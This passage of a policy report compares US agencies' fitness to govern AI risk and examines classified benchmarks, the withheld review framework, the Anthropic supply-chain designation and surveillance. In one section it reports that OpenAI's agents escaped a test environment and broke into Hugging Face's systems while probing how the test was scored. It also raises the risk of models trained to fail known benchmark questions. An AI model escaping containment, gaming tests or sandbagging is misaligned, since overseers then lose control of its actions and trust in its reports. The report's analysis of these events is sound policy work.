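| US naval reactors | Navy with the AEC, later the Energy Department | Little, because other military reactors failed | All three, since contractors build to the Navy's orders and its accident risks come mainly from engineering |
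| Soviet weapons after 1991 | Defense Department, with Energy and State | Partly, through its budget and military contacts | Private developers; fast change |
| Asteroids | NASA | Little, because the physics makes forecasting easy | All three |
| Pandemics | Health department, White House and FEMA in turn | Partly, because nobody was sure who led | Private developers of the hazard; adversaries, in natural outbreaks |

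Seven cases cannot isolate the effect of ownership, because agencies also differ in funding, leadership, outside oversight and how predictable their hazard is. Even if each of those four factors had only two levels, they would combine in 16 ways, and seven cases would cover fewer than half of them. The cases are also not a random sample. People remember notable failures, such as the AEC and Katrina, and notable successes, such as the Navy's reactors, but a recent near-disaster in a secret programme would not appear on any list.

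Comparisons within a case are more informative because they hold more constant. The Coast Guard and FEMA worked in the same department during the same storm, with very different results. The American Navy, the American Army and the Soviet Navy all ran military reactors, and only one avoided fatal reactor accidents. FEMA was independent both when it failed in 1992 and when it improved afterwards. The kind of agency stayed the same in these comparisons while the results differed, so competent leaders, protected budgets and the freedom to act quickly seem to matter more than whether the agency belonged to the security community.

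The AEC is the main exception. It is also the closest match to AI, because private companies wanted to build and sell nuclear technology. The agency's structure mattered because one group had to choose between speed and safety. That is a good reason to keep decisions on AI thresholds and release away from any body that has promised to win a race or build up an industry. The programme to secure Soviet weapons and Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, support giving the Defense Department a large role in countermeasures and incident response, where its money, aircraft and experience with large contracts are useful.

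None of the cases combines all three features of AI, though pandemics come closest on speed. Matheny says that AI, computer attacks and diseases can all copy themselves, which leads officials to think they have weeks when they have only days. Regulators had much more time with reactors, since a plant took years to build and could not leave its site. A company can change an AI model several times while an agency is still writing a rule about an earlier version.

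At first, few governments will have enough experts to staff separate agencies for promoting, testing and regulating AI. Congress faced the same shortage after the dispute over the Detroit reactor. Its staff advised against splitting the AEC for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for a purely regulatory agency. That was a sensible judgement when the country had hardly any commercial reactors. But Congress did not split the AEC until 1974, by which time companies had built, ordered or announced almost 250 reactors.

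## What secrecy adds and what it costs

The Atomic Energy Commission hid disappointing results from its cooling tests to avoid a public argument about safety, although no enemy could have used those results to build a weapon. Tests of AI models will produce some results that would help an attacker and others that would mostly embarrass a company or an official. An agency can classify both kinds, and people without clearances usually cannot tell which kind it is withholding.

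### What classification makes possible

Testers with clearances can use material that no public test contains. Suppose the NSA knows that a foreign intelligence service breaks into power companies through an unpublished software flaw. The agency can check whether a new model finds the same flaw unaided, to learn whether thousands of people may soon be capable of attacks that only one government could carry out before. Publishing the test would reveal the flaw and warn the foreign service that the NSA knew about the break-ins.

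Intelligence agencies had examined models before 2026, but only in a limited way. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* described "a lot of hand holding" by companies, which explained what they expected each model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to study models without that help. This account comes from one anonymous person. Still, testers who rely on the developer's explanation will probably miss whatever the developer missed.

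Secrecy also lets researchers study dangerous abilities without publishing instructions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that tests models, developed it with the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) and ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

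Scale keeps the test data out of circulation because models do misleadingly well on questions they saw in training. For example, a model that would get half of 600 questions right without having seen them would score 67 percent if 200 had leaked into its training data and it got all of those right. When a high score brings extra precautions, a developer could instead be tempted to train the model to fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

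But DualChem also shows that a civilian body and a company can keep test questions private and still publish the overall results. Classification adds criminal penalties for leaks and allows the use of intelligence, but it excludes everyone without a clearance. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that many security staff at the companies running critical infrastructure will not know the results either. The case for secrecy is therefore very strong for the questions and much weaker for the general criteria and the scores.

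### The halt to CAISI's reports

About a week after Trump signed the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to unnamed people. The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation, and were annoyed that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's power. If these accounts are right, the halt came at least partly from a struggle over who controls evaluation, though officials who were losing that struggle had a reason to describe it this way.

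Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. His best example is CAISI's public work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI had compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and described their security flaws so that businesses could avoid unsafe products. Classified reports would have been little use to those businesses.

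The White House order has the three lead agencies decide together when to share assessments with developers and researchers, and reserves only the "determination" about covered models for the NSA's director. Budd misreads the order when he writes in the letter that the director decides when to share assessments.

Whatever reply Budd received, the administration had not restored the reports by 8 November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. Setting up new procedures was supposed to explain the halt, but the order's last deadline for that work had passed on 1 August, more than three months earlier.

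The centre still publishes methods but not its findings about particular models, so the Associated Press is too broad when it also writes that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre helped to write the October guidance on AI incidents, and on 24 November it requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Other laboratories can use the methods, but a hospital deciding whether to install a model needs the findings. The last of the October practices is for companies to share details of incidents with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*), but the government has not applied similar advice to its own test results.

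### Setting the threshold and applying it

FAS objects that the NSA helps to set the classified threshold and then decides alone which models meet it. The director could designate a harmless model, which would waste its developer's time and officials' effort, or miss a dangerous one, which the company may then release without the needed safeguards. Developers also cannot check whether the NSA treats them and their competitors alike, which gives them less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

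The order provides some internal checks. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share the work on the benchmark, and the director must consult several officials before deciding. But none of these agencies or officials is independent of the administration, and the order does not provide for an appeal.

Regulators often both write rules and apply them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors, but it publishes most of its rules, and a company or a neighbour can challenge a licence in a hearing and then in court. The NSA's combined role is less unusual than the lack of any public way to contest its decisions. If Congress had another agency set the threshold but kept the threshold and the decisions secret, most of the problem would remain.

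### Outside scrutiny that the order leaves out

Hickok says the order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress, gives no role to GAO (Congress's auditor), and offers no access through freedom-of-information requests. The text supports her first point, since Section 3 requires no report to Congress of any kind. Committees can still call officials to testify, and Congress can pass a law requiring reports.

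She is also right that the order never mentions GAO. It does not need to, because GAO's powers come from statute, which an executive order cannot override. The omission still matters in practice, because administrations of both parties have resisted GAO audits of intelligence work. Officials might be able to shield the benchmark from audit by classing it as intelligence, but that would be harder to do with the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.

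Hickok's claim about freedom of information is too strong. The order contains no provision on the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to federal agencies anyway. Anyone can request records and sue if an agency refuses. But the act exempts properly classified material, so requests may produce very little.

### The unpublished framework

The dispute over freedom of information soon centred on the voluntary framework for reviewing models. At the start of August, an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but did not describe its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on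 4 August that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details they were to hear that day. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to join, since it would be handing over its most valuable product on terms it had not read.

The White House said parts of the process had to stay secret for national security, and it also claimed the freedom to withhold unclassified material. A spokesperson said, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them" (quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

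A Semafor columnist agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but argued that the government was not concealing a way to certify AI models as safe, because nobody has one yet. Safety tests depend on lessons from past mistakes, as they did with aeroplanes in the 1920s. The columnist thought the framework was really meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would reasonably want to keep private.

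Later evidence partly supports this. The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for a detailed method of testing. But a short document without much technical content should also be easier to publish. The history of aviation also gives some reason to doubt secrecy. In 1926 Congress told the Commerce Department to make public the causes of civil air accidents. The department kept many of its findings to itself until 1931, when public anger over a crash that killed the football coach Knute Rockne made it change. Designers and pilots could then learn from accidents they had not seen. The column concedes that for loss of control, learning from mistakes may be too dangerous.

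The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order does not give officials that power, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that companies know they may suffer for releasing a model without the government's approval. The terms of a voluntary review can therefore matter almost as much as a rule.

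The government first answered Protect Democracy's request with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

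Even so, the government's index of the withheld records gave away a little. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework for covered models | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, cited for the framework's legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
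| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; a cybersecurity law; business secrets |

Officials were clearing partners for early access to a covered model five weeks before they finished the framework, so the government had something to disclose by August, even if its tests were primitive. Officials say they drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason to protect some names but a poor one for hiding how they choose partners. CISA had a similar problem with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which never published clear rules for membership. FAS reports that large cloud and security companies dominated the collaborative's first group of members, and that CISA's advisers asked the agency to be clearer.

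As of early November, no court appears to have ruled on the refusal. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a 2025 case about intelligence records in which the main question was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Disclosing a benchmark that used stolen foreign hacking tools clearly would. The argument for withholding a seven-page set of terms for American companies is weaker on this ground, although the government also relies on other exemptions. The NSA is not a defendant, so even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would leave the benchmark secret.

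### Errors that outsiders cannot correct

As the scoring of forecasters showed, years without a catastrophe reveal little about whether an estimate of its probability was ten times too low. Until the event happens, the estimate can improve only if someone finds a fault in the reasoning or the tests, and secrecy reduces the number of people who can look. If each qualified person who studies a flawed benchmark has a 10 percent chance of noticing the flaw, five cleared reviewers working independently have a 41 percent chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.9^5), while fifty outside researchers would have a chance above 99 percent. Real reviewers are less independent, especially if they trained in the same agency and read the same reports. A public benchmark would also let attackers look for its flaws.

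A government study of reactor accidents shows the value of outside review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in 1975, giving numerical odds for accidents that had never happened. Other scientists attacked its methods, and a review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Critics could challenge the study only because they had its calculations. If it had been classified, officials might have gone on quoting its odds with confidence.

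Secrecy also makes deep uncertainty worse. AI experts disagree about what the danger is and how likely it is, and one agency's secret estimate cannot settle that disagreement for people who are not allowed to see the evidence. They may give the estimate too much weight because it is secret, or ignore it. Test results that show whether a safeguard works would be particularly useful to share. Some still reach the public through the companies' reports and the British institute, but readers cannot compare them with what American testers have found.

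Secrecy can also improve an estimate, because analysts can draw on intercepted messages and companies may admit more in private. American aviation gets some of this candor without keeping the lessons secret. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and controllers, removed identifying details, and published what the reports describe. An AI agency could treat reports of escaped agents the same way.

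### Remedies and their record

A public summary is the easiest remedy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already produces one for very sensitive tests in which mock attackers try to get past the guards at nuclear plants. Each year the commission tells Congress in an unclassified report how many exercises it held and how many exposed serious failures, but it keeps the weaknesses of particular plants secret. The NSA could publish how many models it had tested, how many it had designated and how often it had reversed a decision.

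Summaries can mislead when an agency wants a particular conclusion. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that recorded disagreements, including doubts about whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The version they gave the public left out many of the doubts and sounded much more certain. A useful summary of AI risks would therefore have to include dissenting views, and someone outside the agency would need to check it against the original.

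GAO has shown that auditors can inform the public about secret tests. In 2018 it reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development. One team had guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO did not identify the systems, but it reported that many programme officials thought their systems were secure and had dismissed some test results as unrealistic. An audit of the AI benchmark could be just as informative if the administration gave auditors access.

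The NSA has used cleared outside reviewers before, and their work shows that such reviewers can assess what they are given very well and still miss a flaw in another part of the system. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for officials to listen. The NSA had designed its secret cipher and let five outside cryptographers study it. They found it strong, and nobody has published a practical way to break the full cipher since the government declassified it in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who was not on the panel, found that users could defeat the part that gave officials access. The panel's published report had covered only the cipher.

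FAS would use the Defense Department's research centres as reviewers for the AI benchmark. They would report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined, and would keep full records of each test. The "undetermined" verdict is valuable because it means testers don't have to guess. FAS puts the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year, or 3 to 7.5 times CAISI's annual budget. Reviewers should be free to question the threshold itself, or they may repeat the Clipper panel's experience.

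Inspectors general work inside agencies and can see secret files, so they are well suited to checking whether the NSA follows its own procedures. In 2004, the CIA's inspector general completed a review of the agency's secret interrogation programme, which found that staff had used unauthorised methods. The public did not see most of the review until 2009. Inspectors general also keep their jobs only as long as the President allows. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

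Congress's intelligence committees have more independence, but they rely on agencies to tell them which programmes exist. The CIA briefed only a few senior members about its interrogation programme for the first four years. The Senate committee later spent more than five years investigating the programme and publishing a summary of its findings. During that time, CIA employees improperly searched computers that committee staff were using. The investigation was thorough and corrected many of the CIA's claims about what the programme had achieved, but the full report is still classified.

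For AI, the committees' authority is less clear. The law requires agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities, and officials could argue that testing an American company's product doesn't count as one. The commerce and homeland security committees oversee other parts of the work, but many of their members and staff lack the clearances to see the benchmark. Congress could settle this by naming the committees that must receive the test results, setting a date for each report and requiring a public version. It would also need staff who can judge the quality of a benchmark.

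## Conflicts between security missions and AI safety

Closer supervision by Congress does not change a security agency's main job. The NSA spies on foreign governments and protects secret networks, and the Pentagon prepares for war. People who do this work well may still handle AI badly if they expect an enemy where there is none, want a dangerous capability for themselves, or see a cautious company as an obstacle.

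### Accidents without an adversary

The questions an analyst normally asks about a break-in, who did it and what they wanted, did little to explain the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. By either account, no person or state was trying to harm Hugging Face.

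Security agencies could still have been useful in the first few days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Between those dates, an outsider could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. The NSA is good at ruling such suspects out, which matters because a government that blamed China for an accident might retaliate. But an agency that spends most of its time on hostile states might also be quicker than others to blame one.

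The table shows how the public learned of several incidents in 2026 and what role the authorities are known to have played.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | Who investigated | Known role of security or police agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face, May | OpenAI disclosed part of it in August; an independent researcher later found more | The researcher, other outside experts and OpenAI | None made public |
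| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its own agents | Both companies, outside forensic specialists, METR | Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement |
| Activity affecting RubyGems, a store of shared software | Outside researchers | Outside researchers and OpenAI | None made public |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during faulty tests, from April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Anthropic | None made public |

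The last column is weak evidence that the agencies did nothing, because police and intelligence services seldom announce their work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions the report to law enforcement but not what came of it. The other columns show that companies and private researchers did the publicly known investigative work, and that the companies were sometimes slow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the researcher who found more of the May activity, thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the probing at the time. He may be right, though warning signs are much easier to recognise afterwards.

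OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A network defender knows how to repair a weak barrier around a test, but finding out why hundreds of agents tried to get past it requires studying how the company trained them.

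METR's investigation shows how hard it is for an outsider to investigate an AI company. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove material from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators in a thorough inquiry to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour under investigation disappears. An agency with a legal power to demand evidence could get much of this access, but there is no particular reason for that agency to be the NSA.

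The incident practices that the NSA issued with NIST and CISA in October are good evidence that security agencies can think about more than enemies. The National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cyberattack. The agencies invite companies to report incidents voluntarily to the NSA's AI centre as well as NIST's, and to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Because the definition excludes agents that an outsider has hijacked, investigators must rule out an adversary before calling something a control incident. The NSA is therefore useful at the start of an inquiry, even when the cause turns out to be an accident. It is less certain that its analysts will stay interested after that, since they will still have Russian and Chinese hackers to deal with.

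### Software flaws worth keeping

The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director has usually commanded US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations. An AI model that finds software flaws is therefore both a danger the NSA must guard against and a tool it would like to use.

Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in June that this double role creates a tension. When officials discover a flaw, they can tell the software's maker, who will repair it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. A White House charter published in 2017 sets out how they should choose, in what officials call the Vulnerabilities Equities Process:

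1. An agency that learns of a flaw the public does not know about reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, weighs the flaw's value for spying against the risk to people who use the software.
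4. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the maker, within seven working days if possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

The charter exempts some flaws, such as those covered by agreements with foreign partners. An intelligence report that became public in early 2025 said the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. The report did not say how many flaws the government was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 39 were most of the flaws it knew about or a small part.

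Guariglia's best-known example is EternalBlue, a hacking tool the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used for years. Someone stole it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it the next month in an attack that forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In another case he cites, Chinese hackers got hold of an NSA tool in 2014 and used it for years. These cases show that governments lose control of their tools, but they are weaker support for Guariglia's claim that cheap automated searching with AI will lead other people to discover the same flaws independently.

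A calculation supports that claim. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, 75 percent of the flaws would still be secret after five years (0.943^5). If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, only 3 percent would still be secret. Keeping a flaw secret is hardly worth the risk to everyone else if it loses its value for spying so quickly, and Guariglia concludes that the government should commit fully to disclosure. Intelligence officers could reply that a flaw that stays secret for six months may still help them uncover a terrorist plot, and that they can use AI to find a replacement.

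The June order could make this choice more frequent because it offers the government early access to some powerful models. Any new flaws the NSA found using them should presumably go through the charter's process, whose deadlines suit a few dozen cases a year better than the thousands that Mythos found. Because designating a model gives the NSA an early look at it, the agency might also designate too many models. This is the opposite of the common worry that an agency that wants hacking tools will be too lenient with them.

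The Pentagon has a similar interest as a customer. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the military and national security agencies have used Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Officials who rely on these tools will feel a delay to the next version directly, and might give the delay more weight than the harm it is meant to prevent.

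In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama proposed separating the NSA's offensive and defensive work. Three years later, the NSA instead merged the two staffs so that they could share what they knew. There is a sensible case for that choice, because people who break into networks know best how to defend them. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw that it could have used for spying, and took public credit. In Britain, spies and defenders also share an agency, but the head of the defensive side, the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the committee that settles difficult cases. An American version of that rule would deal with much of the problem without breaking up the NSA. For AI, a defender outside the NSA could likewise use the NSA's tests to decide which models need extra precautions.

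### Rivalry with China

When Clayton, the intelligence chief, rejected a pause in AI development, he pointed out that other countries were carrying on. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he told CNBC in September, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. This is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to holding back a single model for a month while its developer repairs a test environment, because a lead small enough to disappear in a month is not worth much. An intelligence chief watches rivals every day, so he is likely to notice the drawbacks of even a short delay before its benefits.

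David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, accepts the case for slowing down but thinks it is up to the companies. He wrote that their leaders should "stop pretending" they need anyone else's permission. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, so some executives want the government involved.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that talk of an arms race has already weakened safety thresholds. They contrast today's debate with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the atomic bomb and later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Although Starr worked during a real arms race, he wanted the public's values to determine how much risk was acceptable, and he thought a technical expert's role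 in a democracy should end with estimating the risk.

Starr distinguished individual risk, one person's yearly chance of being killed, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. He thought autocratic governments and military organisations gave too much weight to societal risk because they cared most about preserving the regime, whereas democracies used both measures. For nuclear power, he proposed capping each person's yearly risk of death at about one in 10,000.

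For the catastrophes considered here, however, a limit on individual risk would be too lenient by itself. If an event killed 10 million of the 340 million people in the United States, each person would have about a 3 percent chance of dying. Starr's upper limit would therefore permit such an event about once every 300 years. Most people would probably want a stricter limit for a disaster on that scale, so autocrats are not the only people who care about societal risk.

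Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that AI companies should not choose the public's risk limits. They argue that rivalry lowers those limits, citing statements by companies and officials and the ways these groups have redefined safety terms, but they do not measure how much a particular agency has lowered a particular limit. They also want the armed forces to return to military safety standards, one of which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and defines acceptable risk for those that remain. Defence institutions therefore already have safety rules, but leaders in a hurry may set them aside.

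Cold War history gives some support to a more hopeful view. In June 1962, during a tense period, President Kennedy ordered locks that would prevent anyone from firing American nuclear weapons in Europe without a code. Later that year a Pentagon official described the locks in public, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install similar ones. American leaders could see that an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. A Chinese loss of control over AI might also kill Americans, which gives a security agency a selfish reason to share some safety methods with its main rival. But locks don't slow the production of weapons, whereas many AI precautions take time. The example therefore gives more hope for containment and monitoring than for delaying a release.

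### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. During later negotiations, Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its Claude models. It wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current models were not reliable enough. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. Officials usually associate that label with suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage.

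The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued separately over each. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation". Harris and Cho describe the order as permanently blocking the designation, on constitutional and procedural grounds.

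The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would block tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It does not stop other federal bodies from using them.

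Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the request, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled by the end of November.

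In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are some evidence, but judging the odds also requires knowing how many similar requests the court denied, and appeals courts deny most such requests.

The majority's reasoning matters for AI safety because it does not distinguish between kinds of restriction. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons largely on grounds of reliability. To reduce the risk of losing control of an AI agent, another developer might require a person to approve certain actions. If the Pentagon believed its contract entitled it to use the agent without that approval, then under the same reading of the law, the safeguard could count as a supply-chain risk. A company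 that expects this might leave the safeguard out of the version it sells to the armed forces, where a loss of control could do the most damage.

The Pentagon has a serious argument in reply, that an army cannot depend on a weapon its supplier might restrict in the middle of a war, and that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a company's chief executive. This argument justifies refusing to buy Claude, which would have done the department little harm, since by 1 May it had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems. It is a weaker justification for banning contractors from using Claude. A contractor that drafts a maintenance manual with Claude, for example, gives Anthropic no power over a military operation.

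The designation has not crippled Anthropic. Harris and Cho found that some contractors became cautious while more of the public started using Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that on 27 October the company announced a wider agreement to sell to federal, state and local bodies at a discount, and that the company says about 500 of them use its models. But a smaller developer might not survive losing military contractors as customers, so it would have good reason to give in.

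The Brennan Center notes that the Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 in June raised questions about whether the quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part. Allies of the administration denied that it had. Officials had a plausible security reason to act, because users could bypass the model's safeguards. But once a government has punished a company unlawfully, people will find it harder to trust its later decisions about that company, even correct ones.

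### Surveillance

Guariglia fears a similar misuse of power against citizens. Before smartphones, the cost of following someone protected most people's privacy. Intelligence agencies can now buy location records from data brokers and collect private messages, and AI can combine this material into a detailed picture of a person's life. In one of his examples, an AI model infers that someone belongs to a mosque because the person visited the mosque's website, interacted with its social media posts and had their phone there during services. If the inference is wrong and officials approve it without checking, secrecy may mean the mistake is never discovered.

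EFF, which campaigns against government surveillance, warns in the testimony about what agencies could do, but it documents no case in which an agency used its authority over AI models to watch their users. The June order gives the government early access to models, when they have no public users whose conversations officials could read. The risk of surveillance is greater if a security agency takes charge of detecting misuse. Finding the one person in a million who is asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen requires searching everyone else's questions too, many of which will be about illness, money or politics. Companies already search for dangerous requests and can report the few that look serious, whereas an intelligence agency with direct access to the records could use them for many other purposes.

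Guariglia recommends that Congress pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in 2024. This limit would be useful whichever agency owns AI risk, because the FBI and local police buy data too.

### What calling AI a security matter permits

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue leaves ordinary politics, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a nation or its way of life, and that there is no time for the usual procedures. This attempt at securitization succeeds if the relevant audience, which might be a legislature or the public,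 accepts the declaration and tolerates measures that would otherwise break the rules, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights.

Clayton called AI a "national security issue," and Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that superintelligence is inescapably one too. Both are attempts of this kind, and by late 2026 they had partly succeeded. The government had a secret benchmark, withheld even the unclassified terms for reviewing models, and had restricted a commercial product without a public hearing. But developers still took part in reviews voluntarily, courts disagreed about the powers used against Anthropic, and members of both parties were writing ordinary legislation.

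Buzan and his colleagues thought it was generally better to return issues to normal politics, and their theory helps to explain why this is difficult. If a threat persists, governments build permanent institutions to deal with it and no longer have to justify each measure as a response to an emergency. Jobs and budgets in those institutions then depend on the threat. Outsiders cannot easily show that the threat has faded, because the evidence is secret, and a politician who relaxes a precaution will take the blame for any later attack.

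The NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records shows how long it can take to reverse a secret security programme. The collection began after the attacks of September 2001. The public learned of it from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and it ended in 2015 after Congress changed the law. Reversal took about fourteen years and a massive leak, even though a government review board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

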